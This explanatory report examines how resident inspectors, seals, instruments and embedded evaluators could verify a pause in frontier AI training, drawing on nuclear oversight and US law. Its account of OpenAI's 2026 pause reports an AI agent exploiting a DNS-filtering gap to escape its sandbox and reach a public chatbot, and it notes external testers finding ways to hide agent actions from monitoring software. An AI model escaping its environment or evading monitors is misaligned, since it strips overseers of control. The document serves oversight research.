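# Continuous on-site monitoring and resident inspectors at AI data centers

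## What inspectors would have to confirm during an AI pause

On-site monitoring of AI data centers is a proposed way to check that a company has stopped training its most advanced AI models. Inspectors would enter the company's data centers, count the computers, put seals on the idle ones and examine what the others are running. Some might work at one site every day, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear power plants. No such regime exists yet for AI, so the idea is based on published proposals and experience from other fields, chiefly nuclear safeguards and arms control.

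Here, a pause is a halt to frontier training (training of the most capable models of the day) that a developer has promised or a government has ordered. A hidden run is training that breaks the pause and that the developer hides from inspectors. The inspectors' job is to find any hidden run or give others good reason to believe there is none.

### How a training cluster works

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. The computers run a batch of examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, calculate a small correction for each weight, apply the corrections, and repeat with the next batch. In reinforcement learning, a form of training that usually comes after this first stage, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the corrections make attempts like the high-scoring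 ones more likely. Inference is running a finished model to answer users. It doesn't change the weights, and a pause normally allows it.

Accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs), do most of the arithmetic. Manufacturers build them into racks, which are cabinets that stand in long rows. Short, very fast links join the accelerators inside a rack, and a wider network of switches and optical fiber joins the racks. Large training runs depend on that wider network because each accelerator handles only a share of the work and must combine its corrections with those of the others before the next step can start. A rack with 72 accelerators may draw around 140 kilowatts, roughly the average consumption of a hundred American homes. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which liquid coolant carries out of the building. A big site therefore needs industrial-scale substations and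 cooling plant.

Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and the same accelerators are good at both. An operator can switch a rack from one to the other by loading different software, without rewiring it. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to separate because, during training, the model generates attempts to be scored, and generating them is inference. Inspectors cannot tell which kind of work a rack is doing by looking at it, so they need measurements or access to the software.

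### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

OpenAI halted work on its strongest models in September 2026. The trouble began on 20 September, when an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks) was training on a search exercise and was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the agent found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The company stopped that one training run.

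The wider halt followed on 25 September. IANS quotes OpenAI as saying that it covered "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. OpenAI said the halt would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own defenses in further tests. ChatGPT and the public API kept running, according to 北京商报. The pause was voluntary. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*, counted it as the company's second halt in three months and reported that OpenAI expected to pause again as problems emerge. Condon also reported that President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes."

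To test its repairs, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 23 October that the agents found flaws the company had not known about, that OpenAI fixed them, and that training resumed on 1 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* specifies that reinforcement learning and internal use of the most advanced models restarted. The pause lasted eleven days, counting from the first stop, and the wider halt lasted six.

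An outsider could confirm very little of this. Anyone could see that ChatGPT still worked, but that did not show whether training had stopped. The press learned of the halt, its scope and its end from OpenAI, which alone judged whether it had met its own condition for resuming. Reuters reported the restart 22 days after it happened, and unless an earlier notice appeared, an outsider in mid-October could not have known whether OpenAI still claimed to be pausing.

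Two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. They tested the software OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several ways around it, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. Reuters reported that OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. Their review helps assess whether OpenAI would notice a misbehaving agent, but not whether a given cluster was training in the last week of September.

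None of this is reason to think the announcement was false. A false one would have required many employees to keep quiet, and little was at stake in six days because frontier training runs usually take months. But in a year-long pause, competitors would have more to gain from cheating and more reason to suspect each other of it, so a company's word would probably not be enough.

### A developer with three sites

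Every calculation here uses the same hypothetical developer to illustrate the scale of the inspectors' job. The developer has three declared sites, meaning places it has listed as holding its computing hardware. Site A is its own campus. Site B is a block of racks in a cloud company's region, which is a group of data centers the company runs in one area. Site C is a set of locked cages in a colocation building, where many tenants install their own machines and share the power and cooling. At Sites B and C, the developer is a tenant, and the company that runs the building is the host operator.

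| Site | Setting | Racks | Accelerators (72 a rack) | Power (assumed 140 kW a rack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Developer's own campus | 7,000 | 504,000 | 980 MW |
| B | Cloud company's region | 700 | 50,400 | 98 MW |
| C | Colocation cages | 70 | 5,040 | 9.8 MW |
| Total | | 7,770 | 559,440 | about 1,088 MW |

The power figures depend on the assumed draw per rack: at 135 kilowatts instead of 140, Site A would come to 945 megawatts.

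The smallest breach that should worry inspectors depends on the exact scope of the pause, which is up to whoever declares it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the policy institute RAND, offers a starting point. It treats AI development as large-scale if it occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. Site C's 5,040 accelerators meet that definition, and so would the same number at Site A, where they would fill one percent of the racks and draw one percent of the power. Baker and colleagues add that a much higher threshold, perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips, may be more practical, since frontier development was already near that scale in early 2025. Under either threshold, they would count all chips under one company's control together, wherever they are, so the developer could not escape the limit by splitting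 its hardware among three sites.

The choice of threshold matters because a training run takes longer on fewer machines. If the work divided perfectly, a run that would occupy 100,000 accelerators for three months would take about six months on Site B's 50,400 accelerators and about five years on Site C's 5,040. A hidden run on 70 racks would therefore seriously breach a rule written for thousands of chips, but it would be a slow way to reach the frontier.

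### Three claims to check

During a pause the developer makes three claims about each declared site, and the inspectors have to confirm all of them:

- The idle hardware stays idle.
- The running hardware does only permitted work.
- No hardware at the site is missing from the declaration.

All three are about accelerators, and Baker and colleagues explain why it makes sense to account for those rather than electricity, data or algorithms. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little physical space that a search for them would have to be far more intrusive. Accelerators are bulky in large numbers and have a narrower range of uses. Baker and colleagues' framework concerns agreements between states, but it also applies to a pause within one country because the party under inspection can be a private company.

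The claim that hardware is idle covers a period of time, so an inspector who finds a rack switched off at noon still does not know whether it runs at midnight. She needs continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that the rack has not changed since someone last checked it. Seals and cameras are designed to provide that record. The work is laborious at the scale of Site A, but this is conceptually the easiest of the three claims to confirm, because a machine that is supposed to do nothing has no legitimate activity that could hide a forbidden one.

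Hardware that is still running is harder to check. Baker and colleagues describe three ways a developer might break the rules on machines it has openly listed. It might lie about the work, for example by reporting inference while it trains, in which case inspectors need evidence of what the machines actually did. It might truthfully report forbidden work and hope that nobody notices the violation, which inspectors can catch just by reading the report carefully against the rules. Or it might leave some of the work out, for example by reporting the four fifths of a cluster's capacity that serves customers but not the hidden run that uses the rest. To detect this, inspectors have to compare the total computing done with the total declared. Many of the instruments that could supply such evidence for running machines were still unbuilt or untested when the RAND paper appeared in July 2025.

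The terms of OpenAI's pause would have made this part of the job especially awkward. The pause applied to the company's most capable models, so an inspector would have needed to know which model a rack was running as well as what kind of work it was doing. OpenAI had stopped inference with tools on those models inside the company, but ChatGPT, which also uses tools such as web search, still served the public. An inspector could therefore have found two racks doing nearly identical work when only one was violating the pause.

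The third claim is that the list is complete. Baker and colleagues distinguish clusters, the computing equipment, from data centers, the buildings that house it, and they treat an unlisted cluster inside a known data center as a separate problem. At Site A, such a cluster might be in a hall that the plans label as storage. At Site B or C, it might be racks that the developer rents under another company's name, a few aisles from its declared ones. The other two claims depend on this one, because even perfect seals on 7,000 racks provide little assurance if the campus holds 7,500.

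A developer that wants to cheat will choose the claim that inspectors check least well. Baker and colleagues conclude that a whole regime's chance of catching a violation of a stated size is roughly that of its weakest part. Suppose the inspectors would catch a hidden run with 95 percent probability if it used racks declared idle, 90 percent if it used unlisted racks and 40 percent if it used racks declared to be serving customers. The regime as a whole would then have about a 40 percent chance of catching the run, and adding cameras to the idle racks would not raise that figure.

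The rule assumes that the developer cheats in only one place, but the developer could also split a run across several. If each check reliably catches 70 racks but nothing smaller, a developer can combine 24 racks from the idle stock, 23 from those in service and 23 that it never declared into a 70-rack run that no check catches. The remedy in the RAND paper is a buffer, which means setting a lower threshold for each check than for the rule, for example half where the task splits in two. With three claims to check, the threshold has to fall to about a third. If every check catches 24 racks or more, the developer can hide at most 23 under each claim, or 69 in all, one fewer than the run needs.

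### Computing at undeclared sites

Stationing inspectors at declared sites cannot by itself rule out computing at undeclared ones. Even inspectors who know every rack at Sites A, B and C would not see a converted warehouse two states away, or accelerators that the developer rents abroad through a shell company. They can report at most that no hidden run took place at the sites they inspected. The weakest-part rule applies here too, because better inspection at declared sites gives a cheating developer more reason to go elsewhere.

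On-site inspectors can still help detect missing hardware by comparing their counts with sales records. If reliable records show that the developer bought 8,000 racks and the inspectors count 7,770, then 230 racks, or 16,560 accelerators, need an explanation. This check depends on sales records from chip makers and dealers. To search for the missing hardware, Baker and colleagues rely mainly on whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence agencies, with satellite images as a less robust supplement. They consider the effectiveness of all three personnel-based methods unclear. The success of a whistleblower program, for instance, depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

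The three-month run on 100,000 accelerators would be hard to hide because it would need about 1,390 racks and 194 megawatts, along with the cooling to match. A site like C draws under 10 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary data center, but it would need five years to do the same training. That time will shrink as chips get faster and training methods become more efficient. The same forbidden result will also take less hardware each year, so the longer a pause lasts, the smaller an undeclared site could be and still defeat it. Baker and colleagues think it is probably not viable to prevent violations of a fixed size indefinitely.

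## Choosing between visiting, resident and round-the-clock inspectors

Inspectors can monitor a data center in several ways, each of which would catch some kinds of cheating and miss others. They can visit on agreed dates or without warning, work at the site every day, or staff a post at the gate around the clock. They can also work in the developer's offices, which may be far from the data center, and examine the company's internal systems.

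### Visits with and without notice

Scheduled visits work for checking things that change slowly. If Site A held 500 more racks than the developer had declared, a week's notice would hardly help the developer hide them, because crews would have to drain the cooling lines, disconnect the cables and truck the racks away before the count. The workload on the racks can change much faster. Training software periodically saves a copy of its progress, called a checkpoint, so that it can restart after a breakdown. A developer could therefore stop a hidden run on the morning of the visit and resume from the last checkpoint after the inspectors left.

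Unannounced visits give only limited protection against this. In the late 1970s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's nuclear plants, had a policy of inspecting without notice where possible. GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a review by Congress's audit agency, reports that the NRC inspection officials it contacted generally thought surprise made little difference. Plant managers could generally predict the date of an inspection, and an inspector often needed as much as 30 minutes to get through the gate.

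With half an hour's warning, an operator could probably stop a training run and load software for serving customers, but could not empty a hall of undeclared racks or repair a broken seal undetectably. Surprise visits therefore help mainly with checking idle and undeclared hardware, and much less with checking machines that are supposed to be running.

### How the NRC came to station inspectors at plants

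Before the NRC had resident inspectors, its inspectors traveled to the plants from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their working time on site. When NRC staff proposed a change, they told the commissioners that inspectors had so little time to check the work directly that they had to place "considerable confidence in records", which the plant owners kept.

The experiment began in June 1974 with two inspectors, each stationed near two reactor sites. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, the trial ran until October 1976, the commissioners adopted the idea in 1977, and the first twenty residents started in 1978. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 created pressure to expand quickly. At the end of September the NRC had 40 residents on site against a goal of 49, partly because it had diverted staff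 to the accident. By 1981 every operating plant had a resident.

Each nuclear plant now has at least two resident inspectors, and the NRC counted about 150 in December 2022, including some at fuel facilities and construction sites. They read operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and hear safety concerns from employees. GAO reported in 1979 that residents could go anywhere in the plant and enter the control room without an escort. Staff had no chance to prepare for an inspector who was always around, which is an advantage over surprise visits, because staff may be able to predict when those will happen.

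### A resident is not a 24-hour guard

In 1979, NRC resident inspectors usually worked the main day shift, from 8:00 a.m. to 4:30 p.m., and spot-checked other shifts as necessary. Five day shifts cover 42.5 of the 168 hours in a week, or about a quarter. Residents told the NRC that clerical work took 20 to 25 percent of their time, which would leave about a fifth of the week for inspection. Adding a second resident on the same shift allows more inspection but doesn't extend the hours covered. More recently, the NRC has said that residents inspect during off-hours and on weekends only "at times."

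GAO considered round-the-clock coverage and advised against it. Keeping one inspector on site at all times would have taken five or six inspectors per plant. Covering the 168 hours in a week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for leave, illness and training. GAO saw little need for the expense because maintenance and testing normally took place by day and a resident inspector at home was only minutes away if something went wrong.

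That argument doesn't apply to a pause. A reactor accident sets off alarms and the operators want it to stop, whereas a developer with a hidden run wants nobody to notice. Suppose the developer trains at Site A whenever the residents have gone home, and switches the racks back to serving customers each morning. It loses a quarter of the week, so a run that would have taken three months takes four. The switch needs only software, and stopping and restarting would add little time.

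Resident inspectors at a data center would therefore have to work irregular hours, including some nights and weekends that the developer could not predict. They would also need instruments that keep recording while they are away. Living nearby then becomes useful again, because if a camera or power meter raises an alarm at 2:00 a.m., a resident can reach the rack before the operator has had much time to remove evidence, while a team that has to fly in may find nothing.

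Paying five or six people to stand in the data hall all night would be a poor alternative. An inspector on the night shift might notice that a rack declared idle was warm and humming, but she could not tell by looking what a running rack was doing, and Site A has 7,000 racks. An inspectorate that can afford a round-the-clock post should put it at the gate or in front of the screens that show the instruments' readings.

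The benefit of resident inspectors is hard to demonstrate, even at nuclear plants. GAO found that one resident had reported 14 violations in a year and another only two, and NRC officials could not agree on what low numbers meant. Inspectors who reported few violations might have grown too close to the plants, or they might have been passing their findings to regional colleagues to write up. The NRC had set no goals against which to measure the program. GAO still endorsed residents because they spent more time on site and saw more of the work directly. It also wanted to keep the regional specialists, who saw many plants and could compare them. An AI inspectorate would have the same reason to send visiting network and chip experts to help residents who know the building.

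### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 an executive order directed the NRC to revise its reactor oversight and reduce what the order called unnecessary burdens. NRC staff cited the order when they proposed to cut back routine inspections, though some cuts had already started. Each NRC inspection procedure sets a minimum and maximum number of samples, or individual checks, for an inspector to complete. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that in 2025 the staff began guiding inspectors to complete the minimum instead of a number between the minimum and the maximum.

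In 2026 the commission went further, dropping five of the residents' inspection procedures and keeping eight. It moved the parts most relevant to risk into other procedures. The NRC estimates that its changes will cut the hours spent on baseline inspection, the routine inspection every plant receives, by 38 percent. Each operating plant keeps its two residents, and the NRC expects their work to allow smaller and less frequent visits by regional teams. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* also says that plants must still have at least two residents.

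In September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter to the NRC's chairman with questions about whether the agency had properly evaluated the combined effect of its reforms on safety and independent oversight. The letter covers far more than inspections, and its most detailed complaint is about radiation limits.

Routine inspection can shrink by more than a third while the number of resident inspectors stays the same. A pause agreement that promised only "two resident inspectors at each site" would allow this, so it should also specify what they check and how often. Morgan Lewis says one reason for dropping the five procedures was that they had not identified many performance problems. That may be sensible for reactor maintenance, but it would be a weak reason to drop a check during a pause, because inspectors who never find a hidden run may still be deterring people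 from attempting one.

### Watching the gate at Votkinsk

Arms control inspectors have stayed at one site for years to watch for a single thing. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years. They watched every truck that left the gate to confirm that none carried an SS-20, one of the banned missiles. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch at the Hercules plant in Utah.

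The factory was still allowed to build a longer-range missile, the SS-25, which traveled in a closed canister and had a first stage much like the SS-20's. The Americans could not tell the two missiles apart by looking at the canister, so they installed a large X-ray system called CargoScan. In March 1990 the two sides disagreed about how to operate it, and the Soviets sent missiles through the gate without letting the Americans X-ray them. The governments resolved the dispute and monitoring continued, but the episode shows why the parties should agree on an instrument's operating rules before they need to use it.

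At GAO's rate of five or six people per post, thirty inspectors could staff five or six posts around the clock. The effort made sense at Votkinsk because the forbidden object was huge and had to leave by a known exit. The same is partly true of a data center. Portal monitoring at Site A could catch racks that arrive after the first count, or declared racks that leave for a secret site. Inspectors would need permission to open crates, however, because loose accelerators are much easier to conceal than whole racks.

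But a hidden run produces a set of weights, which can leave over an optical fiber or on a drive in someone's pocket. Monitoring the gate doesn't show what the machines inside are doing. It would also be less useful at Sites B and C, where other tenants' equipment passes through the same doors.

### Instruments first, inspectors second?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, cannot afford to keep inspectors at every facility around the clock, as was done at Votkinsk. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that it carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. That is an average of a little over two per facility, though the agency does not spread them evenly. If a data center received about two visits a year at random times, a three-month training run would have a better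 than even chance of finishing without one. The IAEA can accept such gaps because it leaves cameras and seals in place and receives data from some sites remotely. Its inspectors can discover that someone has opened a container when they next visit, or when they follow up on data that seem wrong.

Andersson Sundén and two colleagues infer from past treaties that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of computing, with on-site inspection as the backstop. They studied a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In agreements between two states, the parties inspect each other 95 percent of the time. In agreements among many states, 47.4 percent of the mechanisms use inspectors from an institution such as the IAEA. These institutional inspectors use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate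 of inspectors sent by the parties themselves.

The historical pattern is plausible but only weakly supports the recommendation. The paper gives the ratio without the underlying counts, and with only 99 mechanisms in the database, the lower rate could rest on a handful of cases. The comparison may also understate how much two-party agreements depended on machines. The superpowers watched each other with satellites and other intelligence systems, and all ten of the database's clauses against interfering with such systems appear in two-party treaties. A state that can already monitor the other side by satellite has less need for an agreement that provides for cameras.

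The database is also less useful for planning a pause inside one country, because it contains only agreements between states. The NRC is a much closer institutional match, and it keeps people on site. It does so partly because it needs to know whether complicated work is being done properly, and judging that usually takes someone who understands the work. The IAEA, by contrast, often needs to know whether something has moved, which a seal can show.

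A pause raises both kinds of question. The first, whether an idle rack has stayed idle, is an IAEA-style question. The Uppsala recommendation fits it well, because instruments can do most of the monitoring while inspectors maintain them and follow up alarms. The second, whether a running rack is doing permitted work, is harder to answer. Baker and colleagues found that many of the instruments for that job were unbuilt or untested in 2025. Inspectors cannot back up instruments that don't exist, so until these are ready, people with access to the developer's software would have to do much more of the checking.

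Andersson Sundén and colleagues also propose that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an inspection. They note that states have tended not to demand challenge inspections when the suspect had a powerful patron. A domestic regulator might similarly hesitate to accuse its country's leading AI company, so an automatic trigger would be useful here too.

### Evaluators in the developer's offices

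In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that each frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to this at once and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reported that the pledge included desks, access badges and the right to publish key findings without editorial control. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, expressed support within hours.

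In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI legislation include embedded evaluators. They were not meant to verify a pause. The essay called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training." The usual argument for embedding is that outsiders need to see how a model develops. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model shortly before release could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. Still, people who can watch training for safety problems might also notice training that should not be happening.

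Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in mid-October that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR employees had company equipment and workspace. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reported that they had roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and that the company encouraged employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

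The first large result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came on 5 November and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A report on a pause might lose less to redaction, since "we found no frontier training" reveals little confidential information, but readers would still have to take much of it on trust.

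OpenAI's program began later and offers less. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from OpenAI, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors on 16 November, and their assignments are narrow. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert the controls on them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR will examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and that Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

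Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

In September Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access." NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) had also acknowledged the lack of standards.

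The critics are right that the terms fall short of the pledge. Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable to" that of an employee. Mowshowitz also agrees with the critics but welcomes the program, which OpenAI started voluntarily.

### What an office shows about a data hall

With broad system access, an evaluator could learn things that no one can see from the aisle of a data hall. Large clusters use a program called a scheduler to assign jobs to accelerators, and its records list which jobs ran, on how many machines and for how long. New checkpoints in the company's storage would suggest that someone had been training a model, and the files' details might show which one. In a pause that covers only some models, as OpenAI's did, the evaluator could use this information to distinguish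 a rack doing paused work from an identical-looking rack doing permitted work.

Narrow access would be far less useful. An assessor allowed to examine one selected training run would learn a lot about it but would not find out about a second run on another cluster. None of the assignments OpenAI has announced would give an outsider a complete list of the jobs on its machines.

The rules on conversations may matter even more than the rules on data. A hidden run of any size needs staff, and one of them might want to report it. NRC resident inspectors take safety allegations from plant employees as part of the job. NPR reports that under Apollo Research's terms, assessors approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance must bring the company in before any substantive conversation. That may be tolerable in a study of model behavior, but in a pause it would mean that an employee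 could not report a hidden run to the inspectors without the employer knowing first.

Even with full employee access, an evaluator sees only what the company's systems report, and better terms cannot change that. A developer could run the forbidden job on machines outside the normal scheduler, or alter the records, and an evaluator in San Francisco could not notice the extra heat in a hall in Texas or count the racks there. Residents and evaluators are most useful together because their evidence can be compared. If the scheduler shows 700 racks idle while the electricity meters at Site A show them drawing full power, one of the two records is wrong.

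The evaluators' position also depends on the company's goodwill. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. This would be a serious weakness during a pause, since a developer about to start a hidden run would have the strongest reason to expel its evaluators. A sudden expulsion would at least serve as a warning if the evaluators were free to announce it.

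### Matching the forms to the three claims

Site A is the natural place for resident inspectors because it holds 90 percent of the example developer's racks. Evaluators would work in the company's offices, and inspectors would visit the two smaller sites. The visits to Site C would have to be thorough, because that site alone has enough accelerators to meet Baker and colleagues' lower threshold. The table gives a rough judgment of how well each form of presence would check the developer's three claims, though no one has yet tried any of these forms in an AI pause.

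| Form of presence | Idle hardware stays idle | Running hardware does only permitted work | No hardware is missing from the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled visits | Weak without seals or cameras to cover the time between visits | Weak: the developer can stop a run beforehand | Good, if inspectors can count everything and enter every room |
| Unannounced visits | Fair: may find idle racks running or seals broken | Weak: the wait at the gate may be long enough to stop a run | Good: little time to move racks |
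| Residents, mainly in office hours | Fair alone, good when they can respond to instruments | Fair, if they can also examine the software | Good: they will notice new racks and building work |
| Round-the-clock portal monitoring | None | None | Good for hardware that arrives or leaves after the first count, none for what was already hidden inside |
| Remote instruments with occasional visits | Good | Weak until someone builds and tests the instruments | Fair: cameras cover only the places where inspectors put them |
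| Embedded evaluators with broad access | Fair: job records may show activity | Fair to good, unless the developer falsifies its records or works outside them | Weak: purchase records may reveal a gap |

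## The legal right to enter and stay

Inspectors need a legal right to be on the site, whichever form of presence they choose. In the United States, a developer that pauses voluntarily can admit them by contract. If the government orders the pause, a statute can require the developer to admit them, within constitutional limits.

### Entry by contract

A contract is the quicker route because it needs no legislation. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are already there by consent. Consent also removes the need for a warrant if the inspectors work for the government. Five terms would largely decide how much the inspectors could find out:

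- The inspectorate should choose who enters. If the developer can veto people on security grounds, it should have to do so within days, or it could keep a post empty by rejecting one candidate after another.
- Inspectors should be able to go into every room at Site A, including those the plans label as storage, and to read the scheduler's records in the company's offices. They also need permission to attach seals and cameras.
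- Residents should not have to give notice. For visiting inspectors, the contract can cap the wait at the gate, since half an hour may be enough to stop a run.
- Inspectors can accept redaction of technical details if they may publish two facts without approval: whether the developer has given them all the access it promised, and whether any anomaly (an observation that doesn't fit the declarations) remains unexplained.
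- The contract should state who can end the arrangement, how much warning they must give, and what access continues in the meantime.

The White House has secured a much looser promise. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits. As listed, it commits each company only to hiring an auditor, so each would still have to agree to terms like these five before anyone could verify a pause.

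### When the developer withdraws consent

Under US law, a property owner can normally take back permission to enter, even when doing so breaks a contract. In *Marrone v. Washington Jockey Club* (1913), the Supreme Court held that a ticket holder turned away from a racetrack could sue for breach of contract but had no right to force his way in. Inspectors with an ordinary access contract would be in much the same position.

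Suppose the example developer revokes its consent six months into a pause. Guards at Site A stop accepting the inspectors' badges, and any inspector who refuses to leave is trespassing. The developer can also cut the power and network links to the cameras. The inspectors can sue, and a judge might order the developer to readmit them, but even an urgent order could take days or weeks.

That may be too slow. A training run on 100,000 accelerators for three months takes about nine million accelerator-days. If the work divided perfectly, the 504,000 accelerators at Site A could finish it in 18 days. In practice it would take longer because very large clusters lose efficiency, but a month without inspectors might still be enough to defeat the pause. Even if the developer did nothing forbidden in that month, the inspectors would have lost continuity of knowledge and would have to count and seal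 the racks again.

A stronger contract might require 60 days' notice, keep full access and the pause in place until the last day, and let the inspectors announce the notice at once. The developer could also deposit money with a third party and lose it for locking the inspectors out early. The sum would have to be a reasonable estimate of the harm, because US courts generally refuse to enforce penalties in contracts.

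At Site A, the developer could go further and lease the inspectors their office, with a right of way through the halls. Unlike ordinary permission, a lease is a property right that the owner cannot revoke at will. At Sites B and C, the developer would need the host operators to agree. A guard could still lock the door despite these terms, but they would make a lockout public and expensive.

### Warrants for an ordered pause

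If the government compels entry, the Fourth Amendment applies, which forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a federal workplace safety inspector asked to search the nonpublic area of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm, and the owner refused. The Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant even though a federal statute authorized inspections without one.

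Such a warrant is fairly easy to get. The agency doesn't have to suspect the particular firm if it can show it chose the firm under a neutral plan, such as one based on how often it wants to inspect each kind of business. It can also apply without telling the owner, so the inspection can still be a surprise.

Warrants would work well for visits to Sites B and C, where inspectors could choose dates at random under a plan approved by a judge. They are poorly suited to a permanent inspector, because a warrant normally covers one inspection of a stated place within a limited time. The inspectorate would need either repeated new warrants or a statute that let a judge approve a long stay, and the government would have to defend that statute in court.

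A permanent camera makes the same problem worse because it records at all hours, whether or not an inspector would have had a reason to enter. In *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2023), a federal appeals court considered another kind of compulsory monitoring. It threw out a rule that made charter fishing boats carry location trackers, partly because the agency had not addressed Fourth Amendment objections.

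The Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in what it calls closely regulated industries, on the theory that people who enter such a business expect the government to check on them. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court upheld a warrantless inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard where police found stolen vehicles, and it set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, and inspections without a warrant must be necessary to the regulatory scheme. The statute must also provide an adequate substitute for a warrant, by giving owners notice of what to expect and limiting the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

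A pause statute could probably meet all three. The interest in preventing a dangerous training run is substantial, and surprise is necessary because an operator can quickly change the software on a rack. To limit discretion, the statute could list the rooms and systems open to a resident inspector, and fix each camera's position, field of view and storage period. New York's law confined inspections to business hours, but a data center does business around the clock, so the same limit could still allow night shifts and continuous recording.

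Frontier AI is much less certain to count as a closely regulated industry. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand. It said it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It refused to add hotels, even though they need licenses and must follow many rules. AI developers have a much shorter history of regulation than hotels.

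Supporters of inspections could cite the same opinion's observation that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare." The government would presumably have ordered the pause because it thought frontier training poses such a risk. A court might accept that argument, but Congress would take a risk by drafting a statute that depended on it.

*Patel* also suggests a safer design for a pause statute. Outside closely regulated industries, the government must let a business take its objections to a neutral decision-maker before punishing it for refusing an inspection. The Court added that police who suspect tampering can guard a hotel's guest register until the hearing. A pause statute could give the developer one early hearing on the whole inspection plan, including residents and cameras, and let inspectors seal racks and preserve job records until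 the decision. Whether one hearing could justify years of monitoring is untested, so the statute should also provide for periodic review.

### When access becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The leading decision on access is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). California had required farms to admit union organizers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, as the legal commentary *U.S. Supreme Court Holds That Temporary Access to Private Property* (2021) explains. The Court held 6–3 that this right of access was in itself a taking.

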